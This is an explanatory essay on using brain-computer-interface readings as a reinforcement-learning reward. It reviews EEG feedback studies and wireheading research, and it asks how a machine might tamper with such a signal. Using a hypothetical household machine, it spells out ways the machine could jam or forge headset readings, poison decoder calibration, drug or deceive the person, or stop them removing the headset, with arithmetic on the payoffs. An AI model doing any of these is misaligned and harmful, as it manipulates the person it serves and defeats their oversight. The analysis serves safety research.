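# Protecting a reward signal read from human brains against blocking and faking by the machine that optimises it

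## What would it mean for a machine to take its reward from a human brain?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by score. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to take actions followed by high rewards more often and those followed by low rewards less often. Nobody tells it which action was right. It usually tries to maximise a total over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is one reward and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a board game, the rules supply the reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Most of what people want from a machine has no built-in score, so its designers must find a reward elsewhere.

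A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity for a computer, and some BCIs also stimulate the brain. People have built BCIs to control prosthetic arms and electronic devices. The same kind of recording might show whether a person likes what a machine has just done, and a program could turn that information into a reward for the machine.

A machine can use such a signal in two ways. In plain reinforcement learning, it tries to maximise the reward itself, so a −1 is a loss. In value learning, it starts out uncertain about what people value and treats each signal, including a −1, as evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed a hybrid in which the machine uses its reward signal to learn a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value. The household machine described next is a plain reinforcement learner.

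### One person, one headset

Suppose a household machine plans the day of one person, who wears an electrode headset from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. The machine decides when to cook, which errands come first, when to put calls through and when to leave the person alone. Each hour, a program classifies the brain response the headset recorded, and the machine gets +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval. With ten readings a day and γ set to 1, the daily total lies between −10 and +10. Seven approvals and three disapprovals give +4.

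At three o'clock one afternoon the machine cancels the person's walk to let a plumber in. The reward for that decision takes shape in steps:

1. Event: the plumber arrives and the walk does not happen.
2. Perception: the person notices. A leak that the machine has neglected earns no disapproval until somebody sees the water.
3. Brain response: the person is annoyed, and brain activity changes. It also changes with a headache or a song on the radio.
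4. Sensor: electrodes on the scalp pick up a faint, blurred trace of that activity.
5. Decoder: a program turns the trace into an estimate, here "disapproval".
6. Data link: the headset sends the estimate to the machine by radio.
7. Stored number: the machine's memory now holds −1.
8. Learning update: the machine compares −1 with its recent average of +0.4, finds the result 1.4 worse than usual, and becomes less likely to cancel a walk for a plumber.

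The reward channel is the route from the event to the stored number. The learning update comes just after the channel and receives only that number, so its arithmetic doesn't refer to the person, the walk or the plumber.

Several of the links listed are more delicate than they look. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (Robert Long, 2021) compares sensors by invasiveness, resolution in time and space, and scale, meaning how much of the brain they cover. Most commercial devices stay outside the skull, where scalp, fat and bone keep them from picking out single neurons. Implanted electrodes can pick out single neurons, but they require surgery and the body eventually rejects them. The data link is ordinary even in advanced devices. When Neuralink showed a macaque playing Pong in April 2021, the implant had 1,024 electrodes and sent its data over Bluetooth.

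The decoder also needs training. Long speaks of "grounding" the signals in actual sentiments. The method suggested in the discussion below his post is to present various stimuli, collect the person's own reports, and match both with the recordings. Training therefore still relies on self-reports, and the decoder may inherit any errors in them.

Textbooks say that reward comes from "the environment" without specifying where it is stored. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even the score of a board game must be physically stored in a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle tamper with that object and give itself a high score.

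*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes the intended reward, R\*(s), which depends on the true state s of the world, from the implemented reward, R̃(o), which depends only on an observation o. For the household machine, R\* is high when the hour really went well for the person, and R̃ is +1 when the machine receives the number +1. Designers care about R\*, but the machine optimises R̃, so the headset is useful only as long as the two rise and fall together.

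### Why anyone would want this

The idea of rewarding machines with human reactions predates the headset. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that machines learn from expressions of human happiness. Long's post makes the case for reading the brain directly, as a way to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want. He credits most of its ideas to conversations with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Long sets aside two more ambitious hopes for BCIs, making people more intelligent and "merging" them with AI (the stated purpose of Neuralink). He is interested in BCIs as a source of data, for which a device that only reads the brain is enough.

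Part of the argument is that a BCI collects more data in the same time. A person who answers questions at a computer for half an hour produces only text, but with a BCI they also produce a record of their brain activity, without having to stop to fill in a form. Nobody in the discussion knew how much of that record would be meaningful once the noise was removed. Hubinger posed this as a question whose answer someone could estimate.

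Long also suggests that a BCI could improve the quality of the feedback. Many training methods ask a human judge for a yes or a no, and a BCI could supply a richer approval signal, with more information about how the judge thinks and feels. One commenter gave the example of a response that might score 4 out of 10 on approval, 6 on cringe, 1 on grossness and 7 on funny. The brain presumably registers all of these reactions, but hardly anyone can introspect along fifteen scales at once. If a BCI could read reactions that people cannot put into words, that would be a stronger reason to use one than speed. The same commenter added that the relevant regions lie deep in the brain, and that skin conductance or fleeting facial expressions might work better.

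Long himself calls the proposals very sketchy. He leaves open whether decoded sentiment would work better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10, and he lists cheaper sources of extra data, such as video, pupil dilation and heart rate. He thinks value learning is the most obvious use of brain data but also the hardest to spell out, because it depends on how the brain represents value. Another commenter doubts that more data is always better, since some current designs might behave worse as they get better at predicting a person. The commenter concludes that the field needs value-learning schemes with a principled argument that more data leads to better outcomes.

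The household machine, as described, uses little of the detail that brain readings were supposed to provide. Its ten daily readings of +1 or −1 carry at most ten bits, which the person could supply with ten taps on a phone. To justify the headset, the machine would have to use a finer signal or detect reactions that the person would not have thought to report.

### Two objections

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an August 2021 essay by the pseudonymous writer niplav, describes almost exactly this design. A human with a BCI becomes part of the reward function. The AI system presents a set of outcomes, the human signals how desirable each is, and the system searches for ways to reach the highest-rated outcomes. niplav thinks the brain is unlikely to keep final values separate from habits and from things valued only as means, which counts against the neater option of connecting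 the machine to a brain region that stores a person's values.

niplav's main objection is that the interface merely speeds things up. Someone at a keyboard can probably do everything that someone with a BCI can do: give feedback, inspect a neural network, analyse what a system has learned. If a BCI makes the supervisor twice as effective and the AI system then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. A constant factor offers little comfort against a system that keeps improving, and if no kind of interaction yet makes AI systems safe, a faster version of the same interaction will not do so either.

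This objection seems right against the argument from speed. It is weaker against the argument from unspoken reactions, since people cannot type what they do not know they feel. That dispute depends on whether such reactions exist in a form that a decoder can recover, which experiments would have to settle.

The second objection is that a capable machine may have reason to act against the human. An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps to reach another goal, and some are useful for almost any purpose. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies of this kind unless their builders explicitly counteract them. niplav applies this argument to a human wired into an AI system. If the human can interfere with the system's actions or goals, and the human has different goals, the system does better with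 the human out of the way. Merging would therefore help only if the system were already aligned or were not a maximiser.

In the household, the machine's reward comes from readings of the person's brain, so it would get no more reward if it simply got rid of the person. But it loses points when the person produces a −1, so a machine that maximises its reward has reason to remove the person's power to do that while keeping a supply of +1s. Amodei and colleagues thought tampering particularly worrying where a human is part of the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that human.

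A read-only headset removes one danger that niplav describes, in which a machine with write access to the nervous system takes control of its user. The machine can still influence the person through what they see and hear. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment. After considering the arguments, niplav became somewhat more favourable to BCI research (by a factor of about 1.5, if pressed) but still expected more from other work, such as research on reading the internal workings of neural networks.

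### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

Researchers say a machine is wireheading when it gets reward by acting on the reward channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. The name refers to a wire in a rat's brain. In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist who had just come to McGill University, was trying to stimulate a region of the rat midbrain that governs sleep and arousal. In one rat the electrode missed that region. By Olds's own account, reprinted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, the rat received a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept going back. Olds then starved the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and the electric stimulus halfway down the right one. The rat ran to the halfway point and stopped there every time, never reaching the food.

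Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student, reported the effect in a 1954 paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat spent three hours in a box where pressing a lever sent current into its brain, then thirty minutes with the current off. If the rat pressed more while the current was on, they inferred that stimulation at that site was rewarding. One rate they reported was 1,920 presses an hour.

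Later experiments measured how strongly rats sought the stimulation. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a rat that pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next lever, and tolerated far more painful shocks to the feet than hungry rats would for food. But the effect depended on where the electrode was placed. One animal with an electrode in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access to the lever for one hour or all twenty-four.

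No rat died in the original experiments, according to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), which traces the evidence for self-starvation to a 1971 study. Writers on AI often say that the rats pressed until they died, and AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, says some died of hunger or thirst. More importantly for a brain-based reward, The Next Web also reports that neuroscientists now suspect the current may have produced "wanting" without "liking", a craving with no enjoyment. A decoder could likewise score a person's craving as approval.

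Larry Niven coined the noun "wirehead" in a 1969 story, and its use for machines rests on an analogy. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) traces the machine cases back to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to revise its own rules of thumb. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to good results. One rule that arose did nothing except find highly rated rules and list itself as a contributor to them, which sharply raised its own rating. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a simple grid world in which one tile lets the agent alter its own sensors. Every later reward then reads about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent can otherwise get in the game. The programmers placed the tile there, so the demonstration illustrates the incentive but is not evidence that machines find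 such tiles unaided.

The term "wireheading" is still used loosely. The Next Web applies it to a program that played a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect bonus items. Africa and Ting would call that reward hacking, the wider class of exploits, because the score counter worked as its makers had built it. They use "wireheading" for interference with the measurement itself. A household machine that serves ice cream every hour and collects ten sincere approvals is hacking its reward, but it is wireheading only if it does something like write +1 into its own memory.

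The rat's brain both did the learning and supplied the reward. With the headset, the machine does the learning and a person's brain supplies the reward. AISafety.info distinguishes a machine wireheading itself from a machine wireheading people, which means making them feel good without giving them what they care about. Here the person's brain is part of the machine's own reward channel, so the machine can wirehead itself by wireheading the person.

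A machine that learns to maximise a reward read from a person's brain may get more reward by blocking bad readings, faking good ones or altering the person than by doing what the person wants. The problem is to design the channel, or the machine's objective, so that such tampering doesn't yield more reward, even when the machine is capable enough to try it.

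## What can be read from the brain today?

The information in a brain-based reward depends on the decoder. Most current decoders use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp with electrodes. Many detect the error-related potential (ErrP), a brain response that occurs within about a second when a person notices a mistake. People produce ErrPs involuntarily, even when a robot makes the mistake, so an observer can give feedback without pressing a button or deciding to object.

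Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested reward signals read from human brains mostly on simple tasks, in work such as *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier successes in grid worlds and navigation games. Newer studies have moved on to robot arms, driving, image generators and language models.

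### From a brain wave to a reward

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used ErrPs to train a simulated seven-joint robot arm to reach an object on a cluttered table and carry it to a goal. The ordinary reward is sparse, registering only successes and collisions, so the arm has very little to learn from until it happens to reach the goal. The ErrPs are supposed to supply the missing feedback.

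Kim and colleagues use EEG from twelve people who watched a robot that sometimes acted against their expectations. They filter each recording to keep slow waves between 1 and 20 Hz, where ErrPs lie, and cut it into short segments that start when the person sees the result of an action. A small neural network called EEGNet then classifies each segment. They train a separate classifier for each participant, using only data from the other eleven.

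For the segment at time t, the classifier outputs a probability pₜ that the observer took the arm's latest action for a mistake. A simple formula converts this into a reward:

r_hf(t) = 0.5 − pₜ

When the classifier has no idea, pₜ is 0.5 and the reward is zero. A confident "mistake" gives a negative number and a confident "no mistake" a positive one. The arm receives this on top of the task reward r_env, scaled by a weight α:

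r_total(t) = r_env(t) + α · r_hf(t)

Suppose α is 0.3. If the classifier estimates a 0.9 chance of a perceived mistake, the arm loses 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. If it estimates a 0.2 chance, the arm gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 points. A standard learning algorithm then adjusts the arm's behaviour to increase the total over 250,000 steps.

Kim and colleagues tried five weights and compared them with the sparse reward alone:

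| Weight α | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (sparse reward) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

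The success rate rose from 0.22 to 0.37 at a weight of 0.3 and fell to 0.14 at 0.5, but the spreads are very large. The mean of 0.37 has a reported spread of ±0.45. If that is a standard deviation, it is close to the largest possible for a rate between 0 and 1 with that mean, which is √(0.37 × 0.63), or about 0.48. Most of the results behind the average must then have been close to 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues do not state how many results each average contains for these figures, so it is unclear whether the gain of 0.15 is real. With five results per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.26, and the gain could easily be luck. With sixty (twelve participants times five runs), the standard error would be about 0.08, and the gain would be roughly two standard errors. They ran no significance test, and choosing 0.3 as the best of five weights inflates the apparent gain.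 The better evidence is that all three low weights beat the baseline, and that the arm learned faster with nearly all twelve classifiers at 0.3. Their claim that low-to-moderate weights reduced collisions has little support, since mean collisions rose at 0.1 and 0.2.

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in performance at high weights to noise in the ErrPs, which makes the arm too cautious. The reward formula may also contribute. The arm receives a small reward for every step that the classifier does not flag as an error, so if the weight is large enough, it can accumulate a high reward by taking more steps than it needs.

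A bigger problem is that nobody watched this arm. The EEG came from a public dataset whose twelve participants had watched a different robot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on a similar set-up, Kim (2025) says that the EEG was replayed from an offline dataset and that some classifiers were only marginally better than chance. Replay is understandable, because at one judgement a second, a person would have to watch for 69 hours to cover the 250,000 steps of a single run. But Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched old recordings to the new arm's actions. If the match ignored what the arm was doing, the "human feedback" was noise, and noise can sometimes help a learner by making it explore. A control that fed the arm random probabilities at the same weight would have tested this, but the comparison does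 not include one.

### Live signals and stand-ins

Zhuang and colleagues replaced the person in the training loop with a network that predicts brain responses. They recorded 32 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator and analysed 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. When the car ahead braked without warning, drivers produced a P3, a positive wave 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event. The team then trained a small network to predict, from camera images alone, whether a scene would evoke a strong P3. It was right 82% of the time on a dataset split evenly between strong and weak responses. According to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, scenes the network labelled "strong" evoked a clear P3 in recordings not used to train it.

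The learning car lost up to 1 point per step for scenes with a high predicted P3, 100 for a collision and 1 for standing still, and it got a separate reward for keeping a sensible distance. In the braking scenario its driving score was 79 ± 31 out of 100, against 16 ± 19 for the same algorithm without the brain-derived term and 66 ± 39 with a reward model trained on three people's 2,000 comparisons of video clips. In a left-turn scenario the scores were 57 ± 10 with the brain-derived term, 45 ± 19 without it and 49 ± 28 with the reward model. The gain over the plain algorithm in the braking scenario is large, but the gain over the reward model is not, given spreads of that size and only five training runs each. One of the spreads also looks wrong, because the car is reported to have completed 85 ± 43% of the route, and five numbers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 85 can't have a standard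 deviation above about 40.

The method needs no EEG recording while the car is being trained, so it is easy to scale, but the reward is only a network's prediction of how a driver's brain would respond. The P3 also tracks surprise and effort, which are not the same as disapproval. The car learned to avoid scenes that startle drivers. In emergency braking those scenes are mostly dangerous, but on a mountain road a fine view might startle a driver without any danger.

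Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a live signal in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. They first trained a decoder on EEG from ten people, who each looked at 130 images made from text prompts and marked them "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They discarded trials where a person's two ratings of the same image disagreed. To exclude the brain activity that prepares the finger movement, they used the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press. The best decoder was 80.7% accurate.

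They then used the decoder while people viewed new images. If the decoder estimated at least a 0.5 probability that the person was satisfied, the system kept the image. Otherwise a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator tried again, up to a fixed number of rounds. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that people called satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, it rose from 3% to 28%.

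These figures compare the final image with the first one. A system that retried every image, or retried at random, would also improve on its first attempt, so the comparison does not isolate what the EEG contributed. The signal also did less than a reward does, because it only determined whether the system tried again and was not used to train the generator or the language model.

A machine could more easily work out what to change if the signal distinguished between kinds of mistake, which a single −1 does not. In September 2026 KAIST, a South Korean university, announced a method called Neural Value Alignment, which its researchers developed with Microsoft Research Asia and published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*. The method distinguishes a reward prediction error, a brain response that appears when the machine has misunderstood the person's goal, from a state prediction error,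 which appears when the machine has the goal right but pursues it in an unexpected way. In the household example, a person who cared more about the walk than the leak would produce a reward prediction error, while a person who wanted the leak fixed but expected the plumber after the walk would produce a state prediction error.

Researchers recorded EEG from people as they watched an AI system perform tasks. They found different patterns for state prediction errors and reward prediction errors, and a third pattern when both occurred at once, and trained a deep-learning decoder to tell them apart. The system keeps the goal and changes its method when the decoder detects a state prediction error, but goes back to working out what the person wants when it detects a reward prediction error.

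In KAIST's simulations, a machine that used both signals adapted faster when a person's goal suddenly changed, or when some feedback was missing, than machines that used only one signal or only the person's visible behaviour. Although the brain recordings were real, the evidence that a machine can use them to correct itself comes from simulated people. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy. Both matter because a machine that mistakes a wrong method for a wrong goal will abandon a goal it had identified correctly.

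*MindPilot*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, uses a closed loop for another purpose, refining images with EEG feedback until they evoke a chosen brain response. It treats the brain as a black box and adjusts each image based on the response to the previous one. The target is the brain response itself, not the person's opinion of the image.

### How much the brain recording adds

Some studies only decode brain signals, which makes it easier to see how much information a recording holds. For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 people and analysed data from 23. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. Blood flow lags behind brain activity by 5 to 7 seconds, but movement disrupts this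 method less than it disrupts other brain-recording devices. Participants watched or steered a program that moved a cube with a robot arm, landed a spacecraft or played the game Flappy Bird. In the watching condition, the program played well until a random moment, then began to fail. The decoder had to tell good play from bad.

Santaniello and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the decoder's alarms that are right with the share of bad moments it catches. Chance was 0.50 for two levels of performance and 0.33 for three. When the decoder had already seen other data from the same people, it averaged 0.67 for two levels and 0.46 for three. For people it had never seen, its two-level scores were around chance, from 0.44 to 0.54. Extra training on a fifth of the new person's data raised them to between 0.52 and 0.57. The team calls the framework NEURO-LOOP,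 but no program has learned from the signal yet. A new wearer of such a headset would first need a calibration session, and even then the reading would be only slightly better than chance.

A brain recording is useful only if it improves on what a computer can guess without it. Harada and Oseki (2025) tested this with language models in *Cognitive Feedback*. They took existing EEG recordings of twelve people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews and trained a decoder to pick the more positive of two sentences. The decoder was right 79.3% of the time from the text alone, 82.9% with the EEG added, and 75.4% with random noise in place of the EEG. The EEG therefore contained useful information, although most of the accuracy came from the text.

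Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, an older language model, to write more positive film reviews. The trained model did about as well as a copy trained on explicit human ratings. The recordings and the decoder were made before this training began, so it used no live brain signal. The researchers also set the "preferences" themselves, by counting every positive sentence as better than every neutral or negative one, while the readers had only tried to work out each sentence's tone. The trained model completed even hostile openings with praise, which suits the task but is not what a reader of reviews would want.

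*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a 2026 dataset, comes closer to real preferences. It contains EEG recordings of twenty-one people comparing pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. The recordings contained some information about which answer a person preferred. Combining them with existing reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, did no better than the reward models alone, although real EEG did beat noise. The study only analysed recordings, and no model learned from people live.

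An average gain can also hide harm in individual cases. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) defines the gain for each decision as the drop in prediction error when an EEG-informed prediction replaces the system's existing one. A negative gain means the EEG made that decision worse. A headset that improves the household machine's predictions on average over a month could still make its prediction about the plumber less accurate.

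An imperfect decoder can support learning if its mistakes are random. The household day with seven approvals and three disapprovals is worth +4. A decoder that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the person feels, will report (0.8 − 0.2) × 4 = +2.4 on average, and its mistakes alone will give that total a standard deviation of about 2.5. Better days still score higher on average, so the machine learns to produce them, but slowly. Systematic mistakes do not average out. If the decoder reads concentration as disapproval, the machine will learn to keep the person from concentrating, and more data will only reinforce this. All these accuracies also come from decoders that nobody was trying to fool.

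### An error response is not a considered judgement

A perfect ErrP decoder would still detect only that the person has just noticed something they take for a mistake. At three o'clock the person sees a plumber instead of the park and is annoyed. By evening the kitchen is dry and they may be glad the machine cancelled the walk, but the machine has already lost its point. The response also depends on what the person believes. Someone who does not know about the leak will see the plumber's visit as a mistake.

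In the standard theory, a reward prediction error is the reward a person gets minus the reward they expected. If the machine cancels the person's walk every day, they come to expect the cancellation, and the error shrinks towards zero. They may still want to go for a walk as much as ever, but a machine that learned only from prediction errors could treat the problem as solved.

A decoder also learns to predict whatever labels its makers supply. Santaniello and colleagues labelled a program's play by comparing its actions with those of ten near-optimal programs, so their decoder learned to detect bad play by that standard, whatever the participants thought of it. Harada and Oseki used the tone of film reviews as labels. Zhang and colleagues asked people for their own verdict, but within seconds of showing them the image. None of these teams asked participants what they thought a week later.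 Researchers could collect such labels, but earlier brain activity cannot contain a judgement that the person has yet to form. The decoder would have to forecast that judgement. A friend could do the same, and could also use relevant facts that the person had not yet learned.

### Does the brain store values at all?

Better sensors could perhaps read people's values rather than just their momentary reactions, but only if the brain represents those values in some readable form. niplav already doubted this in the essay, and the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue against it in detail in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They dispute the theory that when people choose, the brain scores every option on one common scale, even options as different as an apple and a concert ticket, and picks the one with the higher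 score. Many researchers place these scores in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, because the activity of many neurons there rises and falls with how much an animal or a person values what is on offer.

Hayden and Niv reply that economists infer value from choices. If someone consistently picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, an observer can describe them as maximising a value, but that does not show that their brain computed one. People can choose by rules of thumb that never produce an overall score, such as comparing two flats on rent and ignoring everything else unless the rents are close. Neurons whose activity correlates with value may be tracking something that usually accompanies it, such as attention or the features of the expected outcome. Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain mostly learns directly what to do in a given situation. Some reinforcement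 learning methods do this by strengthening actions that turned out well, without estimating what each option is worth.

The correlations they reinterpret are real, and neuroscientists who believe in a common scale regard them as evidence for it. It will be hard to settle the matter with recordings alone, because both theories predict activity that rises with value. The dispute matters less than it may seem for a simple approval signal, because a decoder needs only brain activity that correlates with satisfaction. Zhang and colleagues found enough of it for a decoder to be right four times in five.

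It matters much more for a machine meant to learn what a person values overall. If Hayden and Niv are right, the brain holds no finished scale of values for the machine to copy, however good the sensor. The machine would have to piece the person's values together from choices, words and passing reactions, and some of those reactions would be to the machine's own actions.

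## How could a machine block or fake the signal, and what would it gain?

The household machine can affect the reward signal as well as the person's feelings. It runs the appliances, sets the timetable and operates in the same house as the headset, so it can interfere at almost any step between an event and the number stored for it.

### Where the machine can interfere

In the plumber example, it is nearly three o'clock, the person is about to lose their walk, and a −1 is coming. The machine could avoid the −1 by giving the walk back, but it could also block or fake the signal.

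The machine can block the reading. Microwave ovens leak radio noise in the band Bluetooth uses, so starting the microwave as the plumber rings the bell might drown out the headset for that hour. The machine can fake a reading by transmitting its own message in the headset's format, with the estimate "approval". It can alter the person, say by pouring them two glasses of wine at half past two, so that they never get annoyed. It can also exploit a badly chosen reward by serving cake with every unwelcome announcement, like the machine that serves ice cream every hour. In that case the fault lies with the designers, because they treated a pleasant moment as proof that the day was well planned.

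Similar moves exist along the whole channel:

| Link | What the machine does | Kind of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Serves cake with bad news | Exploiting a badly chosen reward |
| Perception | Shuts the door on the leak so that nobody sees it | Altering the person (their beliefs) |
| Brain response | Pours wine before the bad news | Altering the person (their mood) |
| Sensor | Sends the person up a ladder, so that muscle activity swamps the EEG | Blocking |
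| Decoder | Slips false labels into the next calibration, so that annoyance is decoded as approval | Faking |
| Data link | Starts the microwave, or transmits a forged "approval" | Blocking or faking |
| Stored number | Deletes the −1, or writes +1 over it | Blocking or faking |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses different categories. It starts from the implemented reward function, the object (usually a computer program) that turns information about the world into a number. For the headset, that is the decoder and the rule that approval is worth +1. Reward-function tampering means inappropriately changing this function, its output or the feedback that trains it. Input tampering means corrupting the information that the function receives. The cake falls under what the paper calls gaming, rather than tampering, because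 it leaves the measurement alone.

A toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid illustrates both kinds of tampering. The designers want diamonds in the goal area. In one version, the reward function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. It maximises observed reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. In another version, the reward depends on what the agent sees, four squares at a time, and the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like little pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with them and then walking to the goal area. These results describe the best possible policy, which a trained agent may or may not find.

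The person is hard to place in this scheme because their brain could count as the judge or as a sensor that reports on the day. Giving them wine would tamper with the reward function in the first case and with the input in the second. Everitt and colleagues accept that their definitions depend on which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function and on what the designers assume will stay fixed. An agent that turns its head changes its camera's input, but this is tampering only if the change goes beyond the range that the designers intended. If the machine suggests that the person work in the garden while the plumber drills, it may be showing consideration or hiding the noise. No formula can determine which it is, so the designers have to say what they would have allowed.

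### What each move earns

Suppose the day with seven approvals and three disapprovals is typical. The person then approves of 70% of the hours in which the machine does its job without interfering, and the average reward for those hours is 0.4. The gain from interference depends on the number that the machine stores when no reading arrives, which designers could easily choose without much thought.

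Suppose a person approves of 70% of a machine's hours of work, each scored +1, and disapproves of the rest, each scored −1. Without interference, the machine earns an average of 0.4 an hour. If a missing reading counts as 0, blocking only the disapprovals raises the average to 0.7. Blocking every reading earns 0, which is better than not interfering only when the person disapproves of more than half the hours. If a missing reading counts as −1, blocking disapprovals leaves the average at 0.4. Faking an approval every hour earns +1 an hour under either rule, because no reading is missing.

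| What the machine does | Missing reading counts as 0 | Missing reading counts as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blocks only bad readings | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Blocks every reading | 0 | −1 |
| Fakes every reading | 1 | 1 |

To block only the bad readings, the machine has to identify them. This is easy if it can inspect each message before storing it. If it has to jam the radio in advance, it must predict the person's reaction. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, for good and bad hours alike, and jams whenever it predicts a −1. With missing readings counted as 0, its average reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3 an hour, which beats the 0.4 from honest work only if q is above 0.7. At 80% accuracy it would average 0.5. A machine that has planned someone's days for a month may well be that accurate, especially as it causes many of the bad hours itself.

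### What should a missing reading count as?

If a missing reading has value m, blocking the bad readings adds 0.3 × (m + 1) an hour to the reward from honest work, so the machine gains from blocking whenever m is above −1.

Some natural-looking rules are worse than scoring a missing reading as 0. Designers might ignore missing hours and score the machine on the average of the readings that arrive. If the machine then blocks every disapproval, its average is +1, the same as it would get by faking. Filling each gap with the machine's own recent average also lets it approach +1, but more slowly. Starting from 0.4, the average rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 once the blocking begins, then to about 0.95, and continues towards 1.

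The −1 rule removes the gain from blocking, but it creates a new problem when the person wants to take the headset off. Suppose they want to go swimming for two hours. The machine expects 0.8 points from those hours with the headset on and gets −2 with it off. It therefore stands to gain 2.8 points by preventing the swim, for example by booking a phone call for that time. Under the 0 rule it stands to gain only 0.8. If the machine instead expects −0.4 an hour with the headset on, it does better under the 0 rule when the headset is off.

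Setting m to 0.4, the honest average, would make the machine indifferent to the swim, but it could then earn 0.82 an hour by blocking the bad readings. No fixed value of m removes both incentives unless the person always approves or always disapproves. A better rule would have to account for why the reading is missing.

Research on "monitored" decision problems does not assign a number to a reward that exists but that the agent cannot observe. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) marks such a reward with a separate symbol, ⊥. In one of its examples, an agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, which lets it see its rewards but incurs a penalty. The rewards still count when monitoring is off, so the best policy is to walk to the goal and leave it off. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the idea to a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer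 observes any reward, but the task stays the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

On this view, a jammed hour is worth whatever the person would have signalled, so the machine gains nothing by jamming, and a swim is as good as the person finds it. But the machine still has to estimate that value, and the agent in the 2025 paper assumes the worst about rewards it can never observe. In the paper's example, one action leads to gold bars and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. The cautious agent takes the gold. If the headset is not waterproof, no swim will ever produce a reading, so a household machine with the same caution would count every swim as a bad hour and would again have a reason to stop the person from swimming.

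The examples in both papers concern missing rewards. The machine's learning program processes a forged +1 like any other reward, and no rule about missing readings applies to it.

### From a possible gain to an incentive

The arithmetic gives the size of the gain. To conclude that the machine would go after it, one needs three premises:

1. The machine selects its actions by the reward it expects from them.
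2. Some action open to it affects the channel.
3. It can foresee that this effect will raise its reward.

A machine in the same house can almost certainly affect the channel. Even a very narrow set of actions may be enough. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of ordinary moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

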